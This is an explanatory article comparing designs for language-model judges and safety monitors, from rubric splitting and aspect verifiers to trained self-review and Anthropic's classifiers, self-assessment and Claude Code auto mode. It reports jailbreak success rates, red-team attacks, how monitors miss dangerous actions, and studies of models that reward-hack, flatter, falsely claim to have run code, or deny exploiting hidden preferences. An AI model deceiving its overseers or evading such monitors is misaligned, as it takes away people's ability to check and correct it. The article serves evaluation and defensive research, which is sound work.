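The main argument for giving each criterion its own prompt is the halo effect, in which one strong impression affects a rater's scores on everything else. The psychologist Edward Thorndike described it in 1920, after finding that army officers' ratings of their men's intelligence, physique, leadership and character were more closely correlated than seemed plausible. A language model that scores several criteria in one reply could make the same mistake. If the answer about paracetamol is kind, clear and well sourced, a reviewer might be too lenient in scoring its arithmetic error, "15 × 20 = 400".

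In the earlier example, separate monitors gave defect scores of 0.05 for ethics, 0.10 for factuality and 0.95 for reasoning, which average 0.37. If a single reviewer's overall impression matched that average, and each of its scores fell halfway between the separate monitor's score and that impression, the reasoning score would drop to 0.66 and the ethics score would rise to 0.21. With a threshold of 0.7, the operator would miss the bad multiplication.

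Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested whether separate prompts help. They gave three inexpensive models 1,021 texts that people had already scored, including chemistry answers, chatbot replies about health, essays by language learners and pieces of dialogue. Most texts had several criteria, for 5,003 verdicts in all. Each model judged the texts twice, once one criterion at a time and once with the whole rubric at once, using the same wording for the criteria.

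| Judge | Cost, per-criterion | Cost, whole-rubric | Change in accuracy with whole rubric | Same, without the essays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $1.84 | $1.01 | +1.5 points | −0.5 points |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | $20.59 | $11.52 | +1.4 points | −0.7 points |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | $4.18 | $3.40 | +0.3 points | +1.2 points |

None of the differences in the last column is statistically significant. Three judges were compared on nine datasets, and only four of the 27 comparisons showed a clear difference. Whole-rubric judging was better for Luna and Gemini on the essays, by about 6 points each. It was worse for Luna on long answers to everyday questions, by 5.3 points, and for Gemini on general assistant replies, by 4.5. After correction for the number of comparisons, both essay gains remain significant, Gemini's loss does not, and Luna's loss remains significant on one of two tests.

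The essay gains are not very impressive, because the judges were bad at this task either way. With separate prompts, Luna gave the same score as the human raters only 14% of the time, mostly because it was too harsh. It was slightly less harsh when given the whole rubric, which raised the figure to 20%. Its accuracy on syntax rose from 13% to 31%, but its accuracy on cohesion fell from 45% to 33%. A halo effect could produce this pattern by pulling the scores for different traits towards each other, though accuracy figures alone can't show that it did.

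Separate prompts multiplied the number of requests by 4.9 but the cost by only 1.2 to 1.8. Most of the cost comes from the judge's output, and the judge has to reason about each criterion and explain each verdict whether the prompts are separate or combined. With Luna as the judge, separate calls cost 1.35 times as much as one combined call on the long answers, which had three criteria each. With Gemini, they cost about 2.5 times as much on dialogues with ten criteria. The texts were fairly short, however, and a long source document would make separate calls relatively more expensive.

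Separate calls have a small practical advantage because each failed request loses only one verdict. Five of DeepSeek's whole-rubric requests failed, losing 24 verdicts, while nine failed per-criterion requests lost nine.

Splitting the prompt also did little to make the judges' errors more independent. Rao and Callison-Burch collected the most confident errors of a decision model called Jev. The three LLM judges repeated Jev's wrong answer in 96.0% of their verdicts when they saw one criterion at a time, and in 96.8% when they saw the whole rubric. If the errors were independent, the figure would be about 50%. Most of these errors were on items where the human raters disagreed, so some may be disputes about the labels.

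So for an operator with three checks, separate prompts seem to add a modest expense while usually making little difference to accuracy. The whole-rubric runs came eight days after the others, so an unannounced model update could have affected the comparison, but probably not by enough to hide a large benefit.

### Spending the same money on one judge

Repeating the same check is an alternative to splitting it. *An Empirical Investigation of Practical LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques on RewardBench 2* (Lail, 2026) measured how much repetition and a narrower prompt help one judge, GPT-5.4. In each of 1,753 examples, the judge scored four answers to a question from 1 to 10. It got the example right only if it gave the correct answer the highest score, with no tie.

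| Judge | Accuracy | Cost relative to one GPT-5.4 verdict |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, general prompt, asked once | 71.7% | 1 |
| The same, with a one-sentence criterion | about 75% | about 1 |
| GPT-5.4, general prompt, average of eight | about 81% | about 5 |
| GPT-5.4, with the criterion, average of eight | 83.6% | 5.3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, average of eight | 79.2% | 1.2 |

The criterion depended on the type of question. For mathematics, the extra sentence told the judge to focus on valid reasoning, correct steps and an accurate final answer. For factual questions it mentioned false claims, and for safety it mentioned refusing harmful requests. These are close to the jobs of the reasoning, factuality and ethics monitors, so the gain of 3 points is some evidence for narrow prompts. But the original prompt covered general qualities such as creativity and depth, so the gain doesn't show whether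 three narrow prompts would beat one prompt that contained all three sentences.

Averaging eight verdicts helped more, but part of that gain comes from the scoring rule, which counts ties as wrong. Ties fell from 353 examples with one verdict per answer to 77 with eight. A monitor that compares a single answer with a threshold doesn't have to break ties, so it would probably gain less. Lail, who works at the evaluation company Composo AI, also turned off the models' reasoning.

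Even so, the results suggest that if three monitors beat a single call to one reviewer, an operator should also check whether they beat a cheaper reviewer called repeatedly on the same budget. Eight verdicts from the small model cost about as much as one from the large model and were 7.5 points more accurate.

### RAND's comparison of grading methods

The RAND report *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) found that splitting a rubric could make grading much worse. It compared a single call containing the full rubric with two ways of splitting the rubric. In "criteria decomposition", OpenAI's o4-mini turned the rubric into a tree of criteria and subcriteria, and an algorithm set their weights using 85 synthetic examples. In the "list of items" method, the judge checked one required item per call, answering yes or no, and the program added up the results.

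The table gives the average distance from the experts' score as a share of the scale, so lower is better. HarmBench tests whether a chatbot complied with a harmful request, so it is the closest to an ethics monitor's job. BioTAQ has 48 answers to specialised biology questions, each with 1 to 22 required items.

| Judge | HarmBench, single rubric | HarmBench, decomposed | BioTAQ, single rubric | BioTAQ, item by item |
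|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.098 | 0.235 | 0.120 | 0.144 |
| GPT-4o | 0.105 | 0.196 | 0.131 | 0.146 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.114 | 0.218 | 0.152 | 0.136 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.146 | 0.251 | 0.175 | 0.148 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.133 | 0.387 | 0.263 | 0.155 |

Decomposition multiplied the error on HarmBench by 1.7 to 2.9. This is not surprising, since whether a chatbot complied is close to a yes-or-no question, and nine weighted subcriteria can give partial credit to an answer that deserves all or nothing. On student essays, where quality has several parts, decomposition made almost no difference for GPT-4.1 (0.136 compared with 0.134) and was somewhat worse for the other models.

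The biology results are more favourable to splitting. Checking one item at a time helped the three smaller models and slightly hurt the two larger ones, but most of these differences are within the margin of error. Dev and colleagues suggest that small models have trouble applying many criteria at once. On a second biology test, in which AI agents tried to order DNA through a supplier's software, checking one item at a time had a higher error for all five models.

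RAND's headline result is that a single rubric cut errors by 9 to 25 percentage points, but the baseline was a different model in each case, not a split rubric. That model was an older judge called Prometheus on HarmBench and the very small GPT-4.1 nano on the DNA test. The study also used no reasoning models as judges. Because o4-mini wrote the subcriteria, the results may reflect those particular subcriteria as much as the effect of splitting in general. An operator with well-written separate criteria might do better.

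More detailed instructions could also increase a judge's error. Dev and colleagues had a language model rewrite the rubrics with clearer rules, examples and a persona for the judge. On HarmBench, this raised GPT-4.1's error from 0.098 to 0.436.

### Splitting an answer into claims

Factuality monitors often split the answer itself rather than the list of criteria. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* tests whether this helps when a judge has a reference answer and makes a single call. The judge had to label each answer as supported, partially supported or unsupported. The study compared four prompts, each with the same inputs and a similar level of detail:

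- The first told the judge to split the answer into claims and look for each one in the reference.
- The second told it to judge the answer as a whole for correctness, completeness and unsupported detail.
- The third told it to split the reference into claims and look for each one in the answer.
- The fourth told it to split both.

The table shows the accuracy of GPT-4.1 on 400 answers from each of three question sets.

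| What the judge splits | TruthfulQA | ASQA | QAMPARI | Tokens per verdict on ASQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The answer | 97.8% | 56.5% | 92.8% | 475 |
| Nothing | 96.8% | 72.0% | 99.8% | 410 |
| The reference | 97.3% | 93.3% | 99.5% | 526 |
| Both | 98.0% | 80.3% | 98.8% | 701 |

On ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions with several correct answers, judging the answer as a whole beat splitting it into parts by 7.25 to 15.5 points for all four models tested, and used fewer tokens. On TruthfulQA, where the wrong answers are common misconceptions, splitting the answer did at least as well as judging it whole for every model, and significantly better for two of them, by about 3 points each.

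The ASQA result arises because the dataset's bad answers are incomplete rather than false. A judge that checks each claim in such an answer will find support for all of them, but it does not check for what is missing. GPT-4.1 recognised only 16% of the incomplete answers when it split the answer into claims, but 87% when it split the reference. The same would apply to the dosing answer that leaves out the warning about cold remedies.

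Splitting both sides gave a worse result than splitting only the reference, even though the judge had the same information and wrote more. Adding steps to a single call doesn't seem to reliably improve the result, which is an argument against putting every possible check into one prompt.

The labels limit these conclusions. The study made the incomplete answers by mechanically cutting correct ones in half, and the complete answers were exact copies of the reference. Splitting the reference detects almost exactly this defect. When the author labelled 60 answers by hand, nine of the supposedly incomplete ones looked fine because what they did say was correct. With those labels, splitting the answer did slightly better than the other methods, and splitting the reference did worst. On answers that Claude models had written in their own words, judges that split the reference called most of the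 full answers incomplete. A monitor like this could therefore raise many false alarms on ordinary traffic, where a good answer needn't mention everything in the source.

### Aspect verifiers

*Multi-Agent Verification* (Lifshitz, McIlraith and Du, 2025) introduced aspect verifiers, which work as a panel. Each is an ordinary language model prompted to check one aspect of an answer and reply "True" or "False". One might check the mathematics step by step, another the logic and a third the facts. The researchers built 20 verifiers by varying the aspect, the method of checking and the model, which was either Gemini 1.5 Flash or GPT-4o-mini.

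The system doesn't block bad answers. It picks the best of several. The base model writes 16 answers to a question, each of $m$ verifiers votes on every answer, and the system returns the answer with the highest share of approvals:

$$\text{score}(a) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{v=1}^{m} \text{vote}_v(a)$$

A vote is 1 for approval and 0 otherwise. For each subject, Lifshitz and colleagues used a validation set to choose the verifiers that worked best.

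With Gemini 1.5 Flash as the base model, the verifiers raised accuracy on competition mathematics to 66.0%, compared with 61.7% for a trained reward model that picked among 16 answers and 59.0% for taking the most common answer. The verifiers beat the most common answer for nearly all of the eight base models, but stronger base models benefited less reliably. For GPT-4o on the same problems, the verifiers reached 76.3%, compared with 77.3% for the most common answer and 80.7% for the reward model.

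One of their tests compares the chosen set of verifiers with the single best verifier queried the same number of times, which comes close to testing whether different checks beat repeated ones. MMLU-Pro is a broad exam and GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Base model | MMLU-Pro, different verifiers | MMLU-Pro, one verifier repeated | GPQA, different verifiers | GPQA, one verifier repeated |
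|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 66.7% | 66.3% | 42% | 39% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 72.3% | 71.0% | 49% | 55% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 67.0% | 64.7% | 50% | 42% |
| GPT-4o | 75.7% | 75.0% | 59% | 58% |

Different verifiers scored higher in seven of the eight comparisons, but mostly by small margins. The GPQA test had only 100 questions, so both the 8-point gain for GPT-4o-mini and the 6-point loss for Gemini 1.5 Pro could be partly due to chance. The average lead across the four base models was 1.2 points on MMLU-Pro and 1.5 on GPQA. This lead may not come from checking different aspects, because the verifiers also differed in method and underlying model.

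One of the paper's examples shows the weakness of voting across different criteria. Five verifiers checked a wrong solution, and one of them was assigned to check unit conversions. The problem had no units, so that verifier found nothing wrong and approved the solution. Three of the others caught the mistake, so the majority was right, but a few more irrelevant verifiers would have made it wrong.

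The method also needs many model calls. With $n$ answers and $m$ verifiers, the system makes $n(1+m)$ calls. If it is limited to 60 calls and uses five verifiers, the base model can write only 10 answers. With one verifier it could write 30, and with no verifier it could write 60 and return the most common one. When calls were limited, the aspect verifiers did worse than both simpler methods because they had fewer answers to choose from. They did better than both when many calls were allowed. With 256 answers per question from Gemini 1.5 Flash, their accuracy on mathematics reached 69%, while the simpler methods stopped improving at around 61%.

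The age of these models is one reason not to apply the results directly to monitoring. Another is that choosing the best of 16 answers only requires ranking them. A verifier that approves almost everything does little harm in that task because it gives nearly every answer the same extra vote, but it would be useless for deciding whether a particular answer is safe to send.

More recent evidence on using separate models is not encouraging. Rao and Callison-Burch combined their judges into juries that took the median verdict, and no jury was significantly more accurate than its best member. This comparison again slightly favours the single judge, but the result fits the earlier finding that large panels can contain only about two effective votes.

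Rao and Callison-Burch found that a second model was more useful for saving money. Jev read all the criteria for a text at once and judged the nine datasets for six cents, compared with $1.01 for the cheapest LLM judge. It was clearly less accurate than a whole-rubric LLM judge in only 3 of 27 comparisons and clearly more accurate in 4. When an LLM handled Jev's uncertain verdicts, the combination matched the best LLM judge at less than half the cost on seven datasets if that judge used separate prompts. It did so on only four if the judge read the whole rubric in a single call, which already costs less and so leaves less to save.

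### Separate reward models in training

Developers have also used separate checks to train base models. In ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback, one reward model gives each answer a single score, and training pushes the base model towards higher scores. In 2023, Wu and colleagues replaced it with three reward models, one for irrelevant or incoherent text, one for factual errors and one for missing information. The total reward for an answer was a weighted sum:

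$$R = w_1R_{\text{relevance}} + w_2R_{\text{facts}} + w_3R_{\text{completeness}}$$

This led to better answers than training on a single overall preference score, and changing the weights changed what the base model prioritised. But besides using separate reward models, Wu and colleagues also scored parts of an answer, such as individual sentences, which gave the base model feedback on where its errors were. A single reward model that scored every sentence might have captured some of the benefit.

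In 2024, researchers at Meta proposed a "mixture of judges", in which rule-based programs and language models check answers against separate constraints. They wanted to stop reward hacking, where a model earns a high reward without doing what its developers want. With constraints, a high score on something else can't offset a false claim, as it can in a weighted sum.

Much of the later work keeps the separate criteria but replaces the separately trained models with a general judge, which checks each item on a rubric written by the developer. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) surveys this work and distinguishes three kinds of rubric. A holistic rubric produces one overall verdict, an analytic rubric scores several qualities separately, and an atomic rubric reduces each requirement to a yes-or-no question. The survey cites studies in which checklists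 of yes-or-no questions consistently beat reward models that return a single number.

Those comparisons are good evidence for writing the criteria down, but they don't show that a separate model should check each one. The losing system is a reward model that learned a general sense of quality from people's preferences and never receives the list of criteria. In whole-rubric judging, a capable reviewer does receive the list.

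A judge's flaws also matter more in training than in monitoring, because the base model has thousands of chances to find answers that the judge wrongly scores highly. A flaw that would rarely matter in use can therefore shape what the model learns.

### Training a model to review itself

A model that has learned to cheat or flatter may also have learned not to admit it when reviewing its own work. Several recent experiments test whether training can fix this, and two of them compare the result with an outside reviewer.

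In December 2025, OpenAI researchers published a method called confessions, in which the model gives its answer and then writes a separate report on whether it misbehaved. Training rewards the report only for honesty, so the model is not penalised for admitting that its answer was bad. *Split Personality Training* (Dietz, Wale and colleagues, 2026) says that the confessions missed little misbehaviour, but notes that the training changes the same weights the model uses for its normal work, which could in theory reduce its performance.

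Dietz and colleagues avoid this by putting the reviewer in a LoRA adapter, which stays off while the base model answers. The adapter is then turned on, and the model reviews its answer. They trained the adapter on examples of 11 kinds of misconduct, such as flattery and invented statistics. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the example reviews, with access to hidden instructions that had caused some of the misconduct.

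The main test used a version of Llama-3.3-70B trained to exploit fictional preferences, such as a supposed liking for answers that mention the populations of countries, and to deny doing so. The table shows how often each reviewer was right about answers that did or did not exploit these preferences.

| Reviewer | Exploiting answers caught | Clean answers wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| The altered model, without the adapter | 0% | 0% |
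| An ordinary Llama-3.3-70B | 46.1% | 1.7% |
| The altered model, with the adapter | 96.6% | 4.7% |

The adapter gave access to information the model would not otherwise reveal. Its written reviews often named the fictional preference behind an answer, although none of its training examples contained one. But the outside reviewer had no information about these preferences and judged from the text alone. With a list of them, it might have caught most of the cases. The adapter's higher false-alarm rate also matters when misconduct is rare. If 1% of answers were exploitative, about 17% of the adapter's flags would be correct, compared with 22% of the outside reviewer's.

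The adapter also beat simple probes in a separate test on Qwen3-14B, with 94% accuracy compared with 88%. Its lead was larger on kinds of misconduct that were missing from the training data, at 91% compared with 81%. But the adapter requires much more computation than a probe. The most accurate version has to process the whole conversation again before it writes a review. A version that reuses the base model's computation was only 85% to 87% accurate in the main test, compared with 96% for the most accurate version.

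*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) makes a broader comparison. It adds a third role, the "observer", to the usual user and assistant. The observer uses the same model as the assistant, but training rewards it only for accurate answers to questions about the assistant. For example, it might have to predict how the assistant would respond to a prompt, or explain odd behaviour caused by a hidden instruction. The researchers checked the observer's answers against what the assistant did.

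An observer trained on Qwen3.6-27B was tested on five kinds of problem it hadn't seen in training, including flattery, lying under pressure and false claims to have run code. The table gives the average AUROC when each method answers without reasoning first.

| Method | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Observer | 0.907 |
| Same training, but given to the assistant itself | 0.877 |
| General honesty training for the assistant | 0.864 |
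| A more capable outside model reading the transcript | 0.828 |
| A model trained to interpret the assistant's activations | 0.796 |
| Asking the untrained assistant | 0.776 |

The first two rows come close to a controlled test of separating roles because they use the same model and training method. Giving the review to a separate role improved the AUROC by 0.03. Most of the remaining improvement came from training, since the assistant also did much better after learning to answer such questions about itself.

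The observer's lead over the outside monitor disappeared when both could reason before answering, with the observer scoring 0.823 and the much larger GLM-5.3 scoring 0.822. The observer might still cost less to run, since it wrote about 1,700 tokens per verdict on average, while GLM-5.3 wrote about 6,100 on one of the tests. These results leave out chain-of-thought monitoring, because the researchers turned off the assistant's reasoning to make the task harder. An outside monitor that could read that reasoning might well have done better.

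It is also unclear how much the observer gains from sharing the assistant's weights. When the researchers trained two larger models on the same data, the models' AUROCs were only 0.684 and 0.647. The researchers interpret this as evidence that access to the assistant's own computation helps. But the outside monitor scored 0.828 without this training, so the training may have suited the two larger models badly.

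As a side effect, observer training made the assistant easier to check by every other method, on average. When the researchers asked the retrained assistant directly about its behaviour, the AUROC rose from 0.776 to 0.892, nearly as high as the observer's. The outside monitor's AUROC rose only from 0.828 to 0.848, so most of the change was probably due to the model reporting on itself better, not to its misconduct becoming more obvious. The researchers advise against using the observer's reports to train the assistant, since that could teach it to evade the observer.

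Trained self-review is best suited to defects that the model has some way of detecting, such as flattery or cheating. It is much less promising for factual errors. Dietz and colleagues found that their reviewer was very bad at spotting invented statistics unless it had been trained on them specifically. They suggest that a model may invent a number without internally representing it as false, which would leave self-review with nothing to report.

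## Evidence from deployed systems

Records from live use show how often a monitor flags ordinary users, how much compute it takes and what happens after a flag. They are much worse at showing what the monitor misses, because nobody has labelled the items it passed.

Labelling a random sample of conversations is rarely a practical way to measure how many harmful ones a monitor misses. Suppose 1 conversation in 1,000 is harmful and the monitor catches 80% of those. About 1 in 5,000 of the conversations it passes is then harmful, so reviewers would have to read about 50,000 to find ten misses. Companies usually count misses against a second classifier, plant synthetic examples, pay people to attack the system, or discover failures by chance. A second classifier may have the same blind spots as the first, and planted examples may be easier or harder to catch than real ones.

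Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, has published detailed figures for three monitoring systems, all of which screen for harmful requests or dangerous actions by AI agents. The figures don't measure how often a monitor catches a factual error, such as a wrong dose, or a reasoning error, such as a bad multiplication. They therefore provide little evidence about how well monitors can check facts or the steps of an argument.

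### Constitutional Classifiers

Constitutional Classifiers are narrow ethics monitors meant to stop Claude from helping anyone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic writes a "constitution" that lists allowed and forbidden kinds of content, and Claude generates training examples from it. The first version, described in Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), used one classifier for prompts and another for answers.

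On 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts, the classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. They increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7% and the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. The increase in refusals was measured on a sample of 5,000 conversations, so it amounts to about 19 extra refusals. It was not statistically significant, and the true increase could have been zero or twice as large.

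People who keep trying are a harder test than a fixed set of prompts. In a week-long public trial, 339 people got past at least the first of eight forbidden questions. Four got past all eight, and one of them used the same method for every question.

The answer classifier couldn't see the question, and some answers look harmless without it, such as the correct paracetamol dose for the malicious parent. Anthropic therefore replaced the two classifiers with one "exchange classifier", which reads the prompt along with the answer as the model writes it.

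Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, compared the two designs by paying people to attack them. They counted a serious failure whenever a single attack method got reasonably detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. The old design had 13 serious failures in 695,000 attempts. The exchange classifier had 2 in 226,000, less than half the rate, but cost about 50% more to run.

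This improvement could be due to chance. At the old rate, 226,000 attempts would produce about four serious failures, and two or fewer would occur roughly one time in five. The exchange classifier also used a larger model to read the answers than the old design did, which is why it needed more compute. Some of the gain may have come from the larger model rather than from the extra context.

### How the cascade cut the cost

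To reduce the cost, Cunningham and colleagues put a smaller classifier in front. It reads everything and passes about 10% of traffic to the larger one. The small classifier costs about a third as much to run, so by the cascade formula the average cost, as a share of running the large classifier on everything, is

$$\frac{1}{3} + 0.10 \times 1 \approx 0.43$$

The small classifier accounts for 0.33 / 0.43, or 77% of the total, which matches the published figure.

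The whole system used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier. Most of the saving came from a newer, more efficient version of the large classifier, which cut compute 3-fold by itself. The cascade contributed the remaining factor of 1.8, somewhat less than the 2.3 that the rounded figures imply.

Sending half as many exchanges to the large classifier would reduce total compute by only about 12%, because the small classifier still has to read everything. Anthropic's final version therefore screens traffic with a probe, which uses almost no compute. Suspicious exchanges go to a second stage that combines a probe with a separate classifier. Cunningham and colleagues found that the two detect partly different signals, so combining them works better than using either alone. This gives some support for combining different kinds of monitor instead of several similar ones.

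| Version | Serious failures | Rate per 1,000 attempts | Extra compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and answers | 13 in 695,000 | 0.019 | 23.7% |
| One exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 0.009 | About 36% |
| Cascade of two exchange classifiers | 5 in 569,000 | 0.009 | About 7% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 1 in 198,000 | 0.005 | About 1% |

The two middle cost figures are estimates from the published ratios, and they are rough because the versions protected different Claude models.

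The last three versions had too few failures to rank their similar failure rates. Together, they had 8 failures in 993,000 attempts, or 0.008 per thousand, which is better evidence that they improved on the original, although the rules for paid attackers changed over the same period. Experts outside the paid programme found methods that defeated the cascade on every question, but they needed a lot of effort and automated tools.

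Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final version refused 0.05% of harmless queries in a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, an 87% drop from the first version. The paper specifies that the 0.05% is the share of all traffic the system flagged during a "shadow deployment", in which a monitor scores live traffic without blocking it. Since nearly all traffic is harmless, the false-positive rate can't be much above 0.05%. The 87% is less certain because the first version's figure of 0.38 percentage points was very imprecise.

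The classifiers' history is a reason not to divide a conversation between monitors. It is not evidence against separate monitors for ethics, factuality and reasoning, because each can read the whole exchange. The risk arises when an operator gives a monitor only part of the exchange to save money, or forgets to include the question, as can happen with Bedrock's tags.

### From test data to real traffic

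Anthropic built another classifier with the US National Nuclear Security Administration to detect conversations about developing nuclear weapons. In tests on synthetic data, it caught 94.8% of these conversations and produced no false positives, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025). The test data contained only clear examples of harmful and harmless exchanges. When Anthropic ran the classifier on a portion of Claude's traffic, however, it flagged some harmless conversations, including ones related to events in the Middle East. Anthropic still judged that the classifier performed well on real traffic.

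A low false-alarm rate on one model also doesn't guarantee a low rate on the next. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic set its classifiers to block more borderline requests than before, accepting that they would also block more harmless ones.

### Claude's self-assessment

The main production example of self-review is a system that Anthropic has used since June 2026. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, describe how it works. After Claude answers, Anthropic's software adds a short instruction asking it to assess the safety of the conversation. Claude then reports:

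- whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request
- what kind of harm it involves
- how urgently a person should review it
- whether Claude refused
- what led to the assessment, in one sentence

The user doesn't see this exchange, and it doesn't become part of the conversation. One call covers every kind of harm in Anthropic's usage policy, so this is a form of whole-rubric judging, but it doesn't check facts or reasoning.

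At a 1% false-positive rate, Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones. The stronger classifier is a model prompted with the policy.

This 78% measures agreement with another monitor, not true recall. Suppose 1,000 conversations are harmful and the stronger classifier flags 800 of them. If self-assessment catches 78% of those 800 and 10% of the other 200, it catches 644 in total, so its true recall is 64%. The comparison can also understate self-assessment's performance, because a harmful conversation that only self-assessment catches counts as a false alarm.

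A Chinese news article, 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), describes the training in more detail. A stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, read the full safety rules and wrote example assessments for Claude to imitate. This step trained Claude only on the assessments, not on the conversations, so that it would not learn to produce the harmful content it was judging. Reinforcement learning then rewarded Claude for using the right format, flagging the right conversations, naming the right category and subcategory, reporting refusals correctly and giving a priority close to Mythos Preview's.

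Claude learned from a stronger model's judgements, so its score against a stronger classifier may partly measure how well it imitates that kind of judgement. It will also tend to miss whatever the model it learned from misses.

### Cost, model size and unfamiliar harms

Self-assessment takes little extra compute because Claude has already processed the conversation. A separate language model would have to process the whole text again along with the policy, which can mean many thousands of tokens for a long coding session. Claude can reuse the stored computations from writing its answer, known as the KV cache, so it only has to read the instruction and write a few tokens. On production traffic, self-assessment added less than 2% to the compute, according to 凤凰网.

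OpenAI said in its October 2025 announcement of gpt-oss-safeguard that safety reasoning had used up to 16% of total compute in some recent launches. That adds about 19% to the compute used for everything else, which is close to the overhead of the first Constitutional Classifiers.

How well self-assessment works depends heavily on the model's ability. Across four models, recall at a 1% false-positive rate ranged from about 16% for the smallest to 96% for the largest. The latter exceeds Fable 5's 78%, so the tests or the models presumably differed. An operator running a small base model could therefore save money with self-assessment but catch very little. A separate monitor avoids this problem because the operator can choose a more capable model for it.

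Claude also recognised kinds of harm that were missing from its training in writing assessments. When Anthropic removed the examples of cyberattacks or financial fraud, recall on those categories hardly fell, and for fraud it stayed at 80% to 90% or more. This is an advantage over probes, which tend to recognise only the categories they were trained on. But Claude surely knew what fraud was before that training, so the result doesn't show that it would recognise a harm that neither its teacher nor its other training had covered.

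### Why it runs in the background

A 1% false-positive rate is far too high for blocking answers. If 1 conversation in 1,000 is harmful, only about 7% of flags would be correct.

Anthropic instead groups the flags by customer each night and sends its safety team the accounts with several high-priority flags in a day. The priority score matters because raw flag counts would mostly identify large customers. A company with 5,000 harmless conversations a day would collect about 50 false flags, while a criminal with 20 conversations could collect at most 20 correct ones.

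Self-assessment has found serious misuse that other monitors missed. 凤凰网 reports that one customer had made more than 100,000 requests involving child abuse, and that Anthropic reported them to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. In September 2026, self-assessment also led Anthropic to a group using Claude Code to automate online scams. These cases don't show how much misuse escapes every monitor, including self-assessment.

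Self-assessment did much worse when Anthropic tested it as a live block. It cut attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54%, stopping about a third of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. Attackers learn immediately when they are blocked, so they can keep changing their approach until something gets through. A background flag gives them no such feedback, but it comes after the user has received the harmful answer, so Anthropic still needs blocking classifiers for weapons and other severe harms.

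### Whether a misled model can judge itself

O'Shei (2026) objects in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context* that self-assessment is circular. If a prompt has persuaded Claude to help with something harmful, that prompt is still in Claude's context when it judges the conversation. A small separate classifier understands less, but the prompt has not persuaded it to help.

The 78% figure doesn't refute this objection because it combines conversations in which Claude refused with those in which it was talked into helping. Refusals should be easy to flag, since Claude has already recognised the request as harmful. The objection is about recall among the conversations in which Claude helped, and the test of live blocking comes closer to measuring that. More than half of the attacks in that test got past both Claude's own judgement and its self-assessment, which suggests that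 O'Shei's objection has merit.

Answering and assessing are different tasks, so Claude may go along with a misleading story while trying to be helpful but still notice the problem when asked directly about safety. It stopped a third of the otherwise successful attacks, so the same prompt does not always fool it twice. Training can also give a model a reason to report things it would not otherwise mention, as in the experiments on trained self-review.

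The objection is stronger for a deceptive model, which could hide its intentions in the assessment as well as in the answer. O'Shei recommends combining self-assessment with fixed controls that a model cannot get around by persuasion. Anthropic's approach is similar, since Zhang and colleagues describe self-assessment as one additional layer and also use its findings to improve the separate classifiers.

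### Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code is an AI agent that writes and runs software. By default it used to ask the user before running commands or changing files, and users approved 93% of these requests. Auto mode replaces most of the requests with a monitor. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that harmless operations such as reading files go ahead without a check, as do edits inside the project folder. For everything else, a classifier running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 decides whether the user authorised the action.

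The classifier is a two-stage cascade that uses the same model for both stages. The model first gives a one-word verdict, with instructions to block when in doubt. If the verdict is to block, the model evaluates the action again and writes out its reasoning before deciding.

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real) | Dangerous actions missed (52 real) | Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
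| One-word verdict only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| With the written reasoning | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Reasoning removed about 95% of the false alarms but more than doubled the misses, because it sometimes overturned correct blocks. The 17% miss rate is about nine of 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. For example, it might treat a request for Claude to "clean up" proposed changes as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic has not found a change to the prompt that fixes this without causing more harm elsewhere.

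A false alarm does little harm because Claude learns that the monitor blocked its action and usually finds another way. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the system returns control to the user. If 1 action in 1,000 were dangerous, only about 17% of blocks would be correct. That would be intolerable if each block stopped the work, but it is acceptable when Claude only has to retry once.

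### Hiding the base model's explanations

Auto mode deliberately withholds some context from its monitor. The monitor is a classifier that reads the user's messages and the actions Claude proposes, but not Claude's explanations or the contents of files and web pages. Claude's explanations could otherwise convince the classifier that an action was safe, and text planted in a web page could mislead both Claude and the classifier.

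In Anthropic's tests, leaving out Claude's messages and the results of earlier actions also helped the classifier catch more dangerous actions. When Anthropic removed the user's messages too, the classifier missed even fewer, but it blocked things that the user had plainly requested.

The exchange classifier shows that monitors need context, but some context can do more harm than good. A monitor usually needs the user's request to make sense of an answer or an action, while the base model's justification can mislead it. An operator can partly avoid the circularity in self-assessment by using the same model as a monitor in a fresh conversation, without the text that might have misled it, but the monitor then has to redo most of the computation it could otherwise have reused.

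Because auto mode's monitor doesn't have access to Claude's reasoning, it can't detect a plan to do harm through steps that each look harmless. Anthropic therefore regards auto mode as a complement to monitoring the chain of thought.

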